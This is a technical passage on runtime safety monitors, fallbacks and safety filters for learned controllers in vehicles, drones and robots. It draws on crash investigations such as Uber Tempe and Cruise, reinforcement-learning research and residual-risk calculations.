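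Engineers can meet such a requirement more easily for the fallback because it does not have to save fuel or keep to a timetable. But a fallback that can fly for two hours and land could probably fly most routes by itself, so the learned controller is worth having only if it does something better, such as using less fuel. The parcel vehicle's fallback only has to brake for a couple of seconds, so the vehicle gains much more from a monitor.

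### How early to intervene

Because the monitor's readings and model are never exact, engineers must decide how much evidence of danger should trigger the fallback. If the fallback takes over too late, it can't work, but triggering it early interrupts the service, which can also hurt someone.

Suppose a vehicle needs emergency braking on one trip in 1,000, and a more sensitive setting raises the share of these cases that the monitor catches from 99% to 99.9%. That prevents nine collisions per million trips. Suppose the new setting also adds a needless hard stop on one trip in 20, and one such stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision. That adds five collisions per million trips, so the more sensitive setting is slightly better. On a faster road, where a needless stop might be ten times as likely to cause a collision, the same setting would cause 50 collisions and prevent nine. The right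 threshold therefore depends on what happens after a false alarm, and engineers have to measure that as well as missed hazards.

Regulators also treat needless braking as a hazard. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated unexpected braking by Cruise vehicles. Cruise recalled the software in its whole US fleet and improved the software's perception, prediction and planning. NHTSA closed the investigation after Cruise presented data showing fewer hard-braking incidents.

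Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, had a computer learn when to intervene. They simulated a six-rotor drone that had to follow a planned route inside a box of airspace. An ordinary autopilot flew it, and the fallback switched off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the mission. They added random wind strong enough to push an unmonitored drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights.

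A rule that opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge of the box treats a drone flying along the edge like one heading straight for it. The learned rule's inputs were the distance to the edge and the drone's speed, each in three directions, and the wind speed in two. During training, it received a penalty of 1 when the drone left the box and a smaller penalty $\alpha$ when it opened the parachute. The designer sets the threshold for opening the parachute by choosing $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ten parachute landings count as much as one escape from the box.

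Any disruptive fallback makes reinforcement learning difficult, because the training normally involves trying random actions. The drone made hundreds or thousands of decisions per flight, and a single random choice to open the parachute ended the flight. The early versions opened it on every flight, so they had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training from flights recorded under the fixed-distance rule.

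Across the settings they tried, the learned rule consistently gave a better trade-off between staying in the box and opening the parachute. They built the rule as a weighted sum of the measurements instead of a neural network so that engineers could understand and verify it. The test covered one simple route, and the simulated parachute created drag only in the vertical direction. A real parachute drifts with the wind and could carry the drone out of the box even if the monitor opened it in time. The threshold for opening the parachute would have to account for that drift.

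Later research studied fallbacks that return control to the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a recovery controller that takes over from the learner to bring a walking robot back to safe states. Handing control back at the first safe state can cause frequent switching, which slows learning. The recovery controller therefore hands control back only when the learner is predicted to run for a set time without triggering another takeover.

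Another approach sets the threshold as a level of risk. In Recovery RL, as *MESA* (2021) describes it, a learned network estimates the risk of each proposed action, and the recovery controller takes over if the estimate exceeds a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. This is convenient, but a limit of 0.05 corresponds to a 5% risk only if the network's estimates are accurate. Miller and colleagues instead designed rewards with which standard reinforcement learning can find a switching rule that keeps the system safe and uses the untrusted controller as much as possible.

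### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport accident investigators' final report, describes the sequence of events using the vehicle's records.

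The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Uber had programmed it to then hold back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The company told the investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to brake during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

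After that second, the software would brake at 7 m/s², the maximum Uber allowed, only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the vehicle hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the vehicle was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop, so the monitor triggered too late to guarantee a stop. Immediate full braking would still have cut the impact speed to less than 20 mph. But Uber had limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph even without the one-second delay. These estimates ignore brake lag and the chance that a slower vehicle would have given her time to walk clear.

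Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system in 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The vehicle missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving. Fortune (2018), reporting on the preliminary investigation, wrote that Uber did this to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior". According to the final report, the reasons were that the two companies expected their radars to interfere with each other and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing commands from two systems. The concern about false alarms instead explains the one-second delay in Uber's own software.

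That concern had some basis. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test vehicle from behind. The count does not show how many of these followed needless braking. Still, braking at a moderate 3 m/s² while the software checked the hazard would have been better than doing nothing for a second. It would have cut the vehicle's speed by nearly 7 mph and done little harm if the alarm was false. Collins Aerospace's taxiing aircraft used a similar graded response, slowing down before any decision to halt.

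In practice, the operator was Uber's fallback controller. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. She spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she kept her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and the investigators describe such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. People become worse fallbacks the less often they are needed, so a designer who relies on a human fallback has to show that the person will still be watching after months without an emergency.

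### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. These facts come from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024), and from a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents are as favourable to the company as possible.

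According to Koopman's reconstruction, the robotaxi was travelling at 18.4 mph when the pedestrian entered its lane 21.5 feet ahead, and braking immediately would have avoided hitting her. It didn't command braking until about half a second later, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph at impact.

The second manoeuvre was a fallback used in the wrong situation. The vehicle stopped within two seconds of the impact, but one-twentieth of a second later it set off again to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over to the side of the road. Its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact. Exponent also found, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, that the vehicle failed to detect where the woman was and got its own position wrong. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not identify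 them. The vehicle reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The pull-over worked as designed for a minor collision, but it was the wrong fallback to choose. A vehicle with several fallbacks therefore needs a trustworthy way to choose among them, and that choice can depend on the same perception that has just failed. In this case, the vehicle lost track of the pedestrian just before a manoeuvre that required knowing where she was.

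Koopman argues that the vehicle should have waited for remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. He speculates that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led the designers to prefer clearing the road quickly. Moving with a person under the vehicle can kill them, while waiting half a minute only blocks a lane a little longer. After a collision, the vehicle should therefore stay still by default until a person or a reliable sensor has confirmed that nobody is underneath, unless it is somewhere like a level crossing where staying is worse. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles because, as NHTSA quotes the company, the software could attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision.

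### When no action avoids harm

Uber's software braked gently because it had calculated that full braking could not prevent the crash. Braking gently when a crash is unavoidable is a poor rule, because a pedestrian is more likely to survive a slower impact. But many safety filters are no better in this situation, because outside the safe set the correction they are designed to compute may not exist.

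Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, built a filter that also works in these states. They describe harm by a function $h(s)$ of the state $s$, which is positive when the system violates a safety rule and larger for worse violations. For a robot near a person, $h$ measures how far any part of the robot has entered a protected region around the person. The peak harm of an action $a$ is the highest value that $h$ will ever reach if the robot takes this action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

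$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is again the next state. If $Q$ is zero or less, the robot can still stay safe forever after taking the action. The calculation is the same as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with the sign reversed, but a neural network learns $Q$ from experience, so the method needs neither a grid nor a model of the robot.

A second network is the filter. It receives the task controller's proposal $a_{\text{nom}}$ and learns to output an action $a$ that minimises

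$$\lVert a-a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\;Q(s,a)+\delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ (here a weight, not a failure rate) is large. If safe actions exist, the second term vanishes for all of them, and the first term selects the one closest to the proposal. If none exists, the second term is positive for every action, and its large weight pushes the filter towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. The robot does not need a separate controller for hopeless situations.

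Suppose a point must stay between −1 and 1 and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit. At position 0.8 and speed 1, it needs 0.5 units to stop, so it will overshoot to at least 1.3, a peak harm of 0.3. If it coasts for half a second first, the peak harm is 0.8. The filter should therefore brake fully at once, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' simulations of this system. From the starting states where a violation was unavoidable, its average peak harm matched that of the mathematically optimal controller.

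They also ran 4,096 simulated trials per task with a humanoid robot that had 29 joints. In the walking task, the robot had to follow speed commands while keeping its whole body out of a protected region. The pushing task added a shove at the start of each trial. They compared FAITH with an unfiltered walking controller and with a control barrier function that treated the robot as a simple body able to change velocity instantly. A higher gain in the barrier function allows a faster approach to the region. The last column gives the average peak penetration in the trials where every method failed.

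| Controller | Walking: safe trials | Walking: task score | Pushing: safe trials | Pushing: task score | Pushing: peak penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier function, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
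| Barrier function, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered controller's score while matching the best safety rate. The pushing results are less clear, because FAITH's lead over the most cautious barrier function is less than one percentage point, which could be chance, and its task score was much lower. The score was lower partly because the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected region when the push was too strong, as the researchers wanted. They counted a fall as safe if it did not endanger the person.

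Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee of safety, because of learning errors and approximations in the method. The results also depend on the weight $\lambda$. The moving point stayed safe in 99.99% of trials at half the chosen maximum weight, but in only 0.01% at a quarter of the maximum. The harm measure ignores how hard the robot hits someone, and the tests on a real robot were demonstrations without safety statistics.

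A safety rate of 99.95% means two of the 4,096 walking trials failed. The robot began each trial standing still outside the protected region and could have stayed there, so both failures were avoidable. A trusted monitor should therefore still be responsible for keeping the machine inside the safe set. Outside that set, no controller can guarantee that harm will be avoided, so relying on a learned filter to reduce the harm sacrifices less assurance. But the trusted monitor should determine when the machine has left the safe set, because a learned filter that misclassified a collision as unavoidable could allow it when full braking would have prevented it.

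## Measuring what the learned controller achieves inside the safe set

A trusted monitor and fallback can keep a parcel vehicle inside the safe set for years even if it delivers no parcels. The number of deliveries depends on the learned controller and on the filter, which changes the effect of the controller's commands. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an ideal filter does not reduce performance in the long run, compared with the best policy that never causes harm. Many researchers have assumed that a filter must reduce performance, because it restricts what the controller can try while learning.

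### The separation theorem

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In state $s$, the controller takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Oh and colleagues add a failure set $F$ and call the result a safety-critical Markov decision process. The goal is the policy with the highest expected return among those that never enter $F$:

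$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\,s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t\,] = 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Much other research on safe reinforcement learning limits only the expected harm from failures, which allows a rare catastrophe if the average is low enough.

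Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set. The next state now depends partly on chance, so an action is safe only if every state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of safe actions in state $s$. A perfect filter $\phi$ then satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s), \qquad \phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe set. The filtered process is the original process with this filter built in. If the controller proposes $a$ in state $s$, the filter's output $\phi(s,a)$ determines both the reward and the next state. The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter.

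The theorem has three parts:

- Whatever the algorithm proposes during training, the system stays in $\Omega^*$.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy's expected return in the filtered process is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original process.

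The claim about safety follows from the induction proof for monitored systems. The claim about convergence holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. To prove the claim about optimality, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best achievable return $V^*$. In the filtered process, it satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

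In the original process, the controller has to choose a safe action itself:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,b\big]\Big\}$$

The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones, so as $a$ ranges over all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both maxima are therefore over the same set of actions. Discounting ensures the equation has only one solution, so the best return is the same in both processes. Running the learned policy through the filter in deployment also produces the same actions and rewards as in the filtered process.

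This result doesn't depend on which safe action replaces a refused one. If the fallback brakes violently where gentle braking would be enough, an optimal policy proposes gentle braking itself. But each violent stop lowers the performance of a policy that is still learning.

### Tests in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a fixed place without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle without crossing a wall.

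The car's observations had 72 dimensions in one task and 40 in the other, far too many to compute the safe set on a grid. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy and a network that estimated how safe each state was. They used these to build two filters. The value-based filter relied on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter used model predictive shielding, permitting an action only if the car could then stop safely within 100 steps.

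They trained policies under each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. For comparison, they trained one unfiltered policy with SAC and another with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how much a policy violates the constraints on average. They ran each method with five random seeds, which produce different policies by changing the random numbers used in training.

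With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations during training in either task. With the value-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up. In the Circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter earned a clearly higher return than the others and learned faster. Oh and colleagues think this is because the filter removed unproductive attempts that ended at the wall.

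These results fit the theorem, but neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter refuses some safe actions because the learned fallback cannot always stop in time where a better one could. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best results, which slightly inflates that filter's results. The experiments are decent evidence that a good approximate filter need not reduce average return, but they do not measure how often a finished policy fails at its task.

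### Why the best average can still be unreliable

Suppose the parcel vehicle earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and 0 for each failure. Without discounting, its expected return is the probability that a parcel arrives. If the best safe policy always delivers, a policy that completes 97 of 100 deliveries is within 0.03 of the best expected return. But if the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000, this policy fails 300 times as often as allowed. Meeting the requirement takes an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 or less, and the theorem does not establish how much training that needs.

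Engineers also cannot assume that training will converge. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies in three simulated environments. In one, a spacecraft had to dock with another while a filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the two got closer. With the same filter and reward, policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) docked in 85% of test runs and those trained with SAC docked in 4%, partly because the environment's designers had chosen the reward with PPO in mind. The filter would still have kept a spacecraft trained with SAC within the speed limit, but the spacecraft would hardly ever have docked.

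Even an algorithm that converges completely can produce the less reliable policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for each delivered parcel, and each minute on the road subtracts 0.01. A hasty policy takes 10 minutes and delivers 97% of parcels, so its expected return is $0.97 - 0.10 = 0.87$. A careful policy takes 15 minutes and delivers 99.99%, for a return of about 0.85, so the hasty policy has the higher return. If a failed delivery also subtracts 1, the hasty policy drops to 0.84 and the careful one stays at about 0.85. The operator therefore has to build the reliability requirement into the reward or test for it separately, because the filter does not enforce it.

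Discounting can also hide failures. Oh and colleagues trained their SAC policies with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward that arrives after 500 steps counts for only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$ of its full value. At ten commands a second, 500 steps take 50 seconds. If the only reward were 1 for a delivery, a vehicle that never arrived would have a return only about 0.007 lower than one that always arrived after 50 seconds. Engineers can raise $\gamma$ or reward progress along the way, as the Goal task does, but a small gap in return still doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in deliveries.

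### Safe sets that are too small

The optimality proof also applies to a filter that protects a smaller safe set, but the resulting policy is only the best one that filter permits. Sometimes performance falls gradually as the filter becomes more cautious. In humanoid walking tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most cautious barrier function cut the task score by 14% compared with no filter, while a less cautious one cut it by 3% with almost the same safety rate.

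The loss can also be sudden. Suppose a parcel vehicle is 1.2 metres wide and its filter requires half a metre of clearance on each side, so it needs a gap of 2.2 metres. If parked vans leave 2.1 metres, the filter stops the vehicle every time, and no parcels reach the houses beyond. More training cannot fix this, so the engineers would have to justify a smaller margin, for example by fitting a more accurate sensor.

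### Rapid switching

A controller that repeatedly proposes forbidden actions can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which is the chatter that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this problem with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. The outermost parts of the figure lay just outside the permitted area, so tracking it perfectly would break the limits.

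A policy trained without the filter averaged a return of 222.1 out of 250 when flown without the filter and 200.2 when flown with it. Part of this loss was unavoidable, since the drone now had to stay within its limits. But a policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 under the same limits, so about 14 of the 22 lost points came from the mismatch between policy and filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also measured how quickly the rotor commands changed, as an indicator of chatter. Training with the filter reduced this rate from 16.4 to 7.5.

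### Deadlock

A filter can also bring a machine to a permanent halt at an obstacle it could have gone around. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this with a point that can move in any direction on a plane. The point has to reach the origin $(0,0)$ while avoiding a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0,3)$. The controller tries to reduce

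$$V(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(6x_1^2 + x_2^2\big)$$

so it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones.

In a simplified version of the example, the command is the direction in which $V$ falls fastest, $(-6x_1, -x_2)$. At the top of the disc, $(0,4.5)$, it points straight down into the disc. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the disc, which here is all of it, so the system stops there.

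Starting slightly to one side does not help. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the top of the disc and the point's position on its edge, seen from the centre. After filtering, the point moves along the edge, away from the top, at speed

$$\sin\theta\,(3 - 7.5\cos\theta)$$

This is negative for any angle between 0 and 66 degrees, so the point slides back to the top and stays there. If the controller corrected both errors equally strongly, the speed would be $3\sin\theta$, and the point would slide around the disc to the goal unless it arrived exactly at the top. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, even a point that started at $(4,4)$, well away from the disc, got stuck.

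Engineers cannot remove such a stuck point by choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters around a controller that would reach its goal from anywhere without the filter. All the stuck points lie on the boundary of the safe set. Under the conditions the paper studies in two dimensions, a bounded obstacle always creates at least one stuck point, but that point may be unstable, so that a small disturbance frees the machine. The paper also gives an example of an obstacle that has a stable stuck point whichever such controller is used. It shows that filters can make a machine circle forever or drift away without limit, although suitable tuning can often prevent both.

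Deadlock does not contradict the separation theorem. A fully trained policy would drive around the obstacle, because standing still earns it nothing. The danger is greatest for controllers that engineers designed without considering the filter, and the remedies change either the controller or the filter:

- Reis and colleagues rotate the function $V$ as the point nears the obstacle, so that the command no longer points straight into it. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates the stuck points for a broader class of systems and also proposes a modified program.
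- *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the controller through the filter. Before training, some starting points around a circular obstacle led to a stuck point. Afterwards, every path in the test reached the goal.
- van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, add a time limit. Their filter lets a machine leave a chosen set but guarantees that it returns in time. If the main controller would be late, a separate controller takes over and drives the machine back. They used it to make a racing drone regain sight of a beacon at regular intervals.

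A time limit could get a parcel vehicle out of a deadlock, but only if engineers have a trusted controller that can drive it away from the obstacle.

### What training with the filter gains

If a mismatch between controller and filter causes much of the harm, training the two together should help. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues filtered the drone's actions during training, subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started every run from a safe state. Compared with training without a filter or any penalty, this raised the return by about 7% in simulation and by 20% in five flights with a real drone.

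Most of that gain did not require a filter during training. A policy trained without one, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, came within about 2% of the filtered policy both in simulation and on the real drone. The filter made a much larger difference to safety during training. In simulation, the drone broke its limits in about 0.2% of training steps with the filter and in 67% to 83% without it. The violations with the filter occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. For a machine that has to learn in the real world, this reduction in violations is probably the best reason to train with a filter.

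A filter can also let a policy do things that would otherwise be too risky. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to send commands less often, which saves communication. Disabling the runtime assurance filter shortened the average time between commands by factors of 1.27 to 1.84 across the three test systems.

A filter can make learning harder by giving different mistakes the same result. Suppose it reduces any acceleration above 1 m/s² to 1. Proposals of 1.5 and 2 then produce the same motion and reward, so the algorithm cannot learn from them that 1.5 was closer to being safe. If the best action is to coast, comparing these rewards does not show that the algorithm should propose less acceleration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing.

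They compare two ways of including the filter. Engineers can treat it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how each change in a proposal affects the corrected action. The best achievable return is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, even the learning steps are identical. The steps differ for deterministic policies, and in the experiments aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that a proposal of 1.5 scores better than a proposal of 2. With suitable remedies, building the filter into the policy matched or beat treating it as part of the environment in a range of environments.

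### Policies that depend on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may learn to rely on it, much as a driver might stop watching the road in a car that brakes by itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the weight of the correction penalty made a large difference:

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
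| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The setting that performed best with the filter was one of the worst without it. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed the dependence on the filter, as measured by average return, and reduced the return with the filter by less than 2%. Even these policies sometimes violated the drone's limits without the filter.

In the docking tests by Hamilton and colleagues, one group of policies succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. Penalising the filter's interventions during training narrowed the gap, with success rates of 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version of the task, policies trained with the penalty did about equally well with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed determines whether a given policy develops it.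 An operator therefore has to test the policy that will go into service, because another policy from the same training method may behave differently.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a policy depends on its safety filter. Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by performance with the filter off, and find that unfiltered training with a penalty for violations works best overall. Oh and colleagues keep the filter on during deployment, so they don't consider dependence a drawback. They are right about performance as long as the filter works. But a dependent policy proposes more dangerous actions for the filter to catch, and it is less likely to avoid harm by itself if the filter misses one.

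### What to measure

Engineers need to measure performance separately from the number of harmful events, and the docking results show why one measure is not enough. In the table below, each row is an average over ten policies, each tested in 100 runs, and a violation is a step in which the spacecraft broke a speed limit.

| Training method | Success, filter on | Steps with an intervention | Success, filter off | Steps with a violation, filter off |
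|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with filter, no penalty | 85% | 69% | 83% | 67% |
| PPO with filter and penalty | 88% | 0.2% | 89% | 0.2% |
| SAC with filter and penalty | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 5.9% |

The completion rate is the share of tasks that the system finishes correctly, and it is usually the figure that customers care about. It does not show how much the filter contributed. The two PPO methods have similar completion rates, but without the penalty the filter overrode the policy most of the time. The completion rate also does not show which tasks fail. If the parcel vehicle delivers 97% of parcels, the undelivered 3% may be spread at random or may all be for the same few houses behind a narrow gap. The second case is worse if someone in one of those houses is waiting for insulin. Engineers should break the rate down by route, weather and type of delivery.

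Spread shows how far a typical result can be from the average, but spread across runs and spread across seeds measure different things. An operator puts one policy into service, so that policy's variation from run to run determines the quality of the service. Variation between seeds shows what might happen when the operator retrains it. Pooling the two hides this difference. Hamilton and colleagues report the 34% success rate as 0.34 ± 0.47, but any yes-or-no result with this average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66} \approx 0.47$. The figure would be the same if every policy docked in a third of its runs or if a few policies always docked and the rest never did. Hamilton and colleagues take the large deviations as a sign that only some policies became dependent, but the deviations in success rate cannot show this.

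Reporting only the best seed is even worse. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and corrected unfair comparisons, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Worst cases reveal problems that averages hide, such as a starting position from which the vehicle always gets stuck. A random sample can miss these problems, since a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Engineers can also search for worst cases deliberately, for instance by having the vehicle approach each obstacle from many directions, but such a search does not show how often a failure would occur in service.

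The intervention rate measures how often the filter overrides the controller. A high rate may come from a poor controller, an overcautious filter or a vehicle stuck in front of an obstacle, so engineers have to look at where the interventions happen. A controller can also have a low rate and still fail at its task. The SAC policies in the table triggered the filter in only 2.6% of steps but almost never docked. A monitor with a faulty rangefinder may record no interventions before a collision. The count also depends on the type of filter, since a barrier function may make many tiny corrections where a Simplex monitor would take over once. Recording the size and duration of each intervention makes the figures easier to compare.

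Testing a policy without the filter shows whether it has learned to stay safe or relies on the filter. Engineers need to count violations in these tests as well as completed tasks. The PPO policies trained without a penalty docked almost as often with the filter off as with it on, but they broke a speed limit in two-thirds of their steps. The drone policy trained without a filter earned a higher return when tested without one, because it could fly where it was not allowed to. Engineers should run these tests only in simulation, so the tests can miss any dependence on the filter that appears only with real sensors, brakes and people.

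## Estimating the risk that remains

A policy that depends on its filter does no harm while the filter works, but the filter may fail on any of the occasions when it is needed. The learned controller's unreliability therefore returns to the safety calculation as a rate of demands, meaning situations in which harm follows unless the monitor and the fallback work. If there are $D$ demands per hour, and the monitor and fallback fail on a share $q$ of them, the rate of harm is

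$$H = D \times q$$

The share $q$ is the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the parcel vehicle's controller creates one demand per 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail on one demand in 1,000. Then $H = 0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}$ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would harm someone every ten days on average. Suppose instead that the operator can accept at most $10^{-7}$ per hour, which for this fleet means one harmful event in nearly three years. The same monitor is then good enough only if the controller creates a hundred times fewer demands, or one per 10,000 hours.

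Only dangerous errors count towards $D$. A vehicle stuck behind a van creates no demand, so the controller can still fail six trips in twenty and meet the target. Engineers cannot calculate $D$ by counting logged interventions, because the log includes false alarms and omits demands the monitor missed.

### When demands are frequent

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the probability of failure on demand only for functions that are rarely needed. Lundteigen and Rausand put the dividing line at one demand a year in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. One demand per 100 hours is about 88 a year, so the standard instead limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

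A hardware fault shows why. Suppose a valve in the emergency brake can seize without anyone noticing until the next inspection. If valves seize at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and mechanics inspect them every $\tau$ hours, a seized valve goes unnoticed for $\tau/2$ hours on average, so the brake is out of action for a share $q = \lambda\tau/2$ of the time. With one seizure per million hours and a yearly inspection, $q$ is 0.0044. At one demand per 100 hours, the product $D \times q$ is $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ accidents per hour, or about 44 accidents per seizure. There can be at most one, because the first demand after a seizure causes an accident that reveals the fault.

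The correct rate is $\lambda$ times the chance that a demand arrives before the next inspection. For demands that arrive at random, this is

$$H = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}\right)$$

When demands are rare compared with inspections, the formula reduces to $D\lambda\tau/2$, the original product. When they are frequent, it approaches $\lambda$, and the controller's quality hardly matters. In the example, a controller that created a tenth as many demands would prevent only about 10% of the accidents from seized valves. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the $\lambda\tau/2$ formula to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test interval. At two demands per interval, the product equals $\lambda$, and beyond that it predicts more accidents than faults.

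More frequent inspection lowers this risk, but it isn't practical for every machine. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through the example of a safety valve on a gas flare. With 20 demands a year, the valve would need 36 tests a year to meet its target, and 359 if the tolerable accident rate were ten times lower. They consider testing this often unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and suggest counting each successful response to a demand as a test. Frequent testing is easier for a road vehicle, since a brake test before each trip takes seconds.

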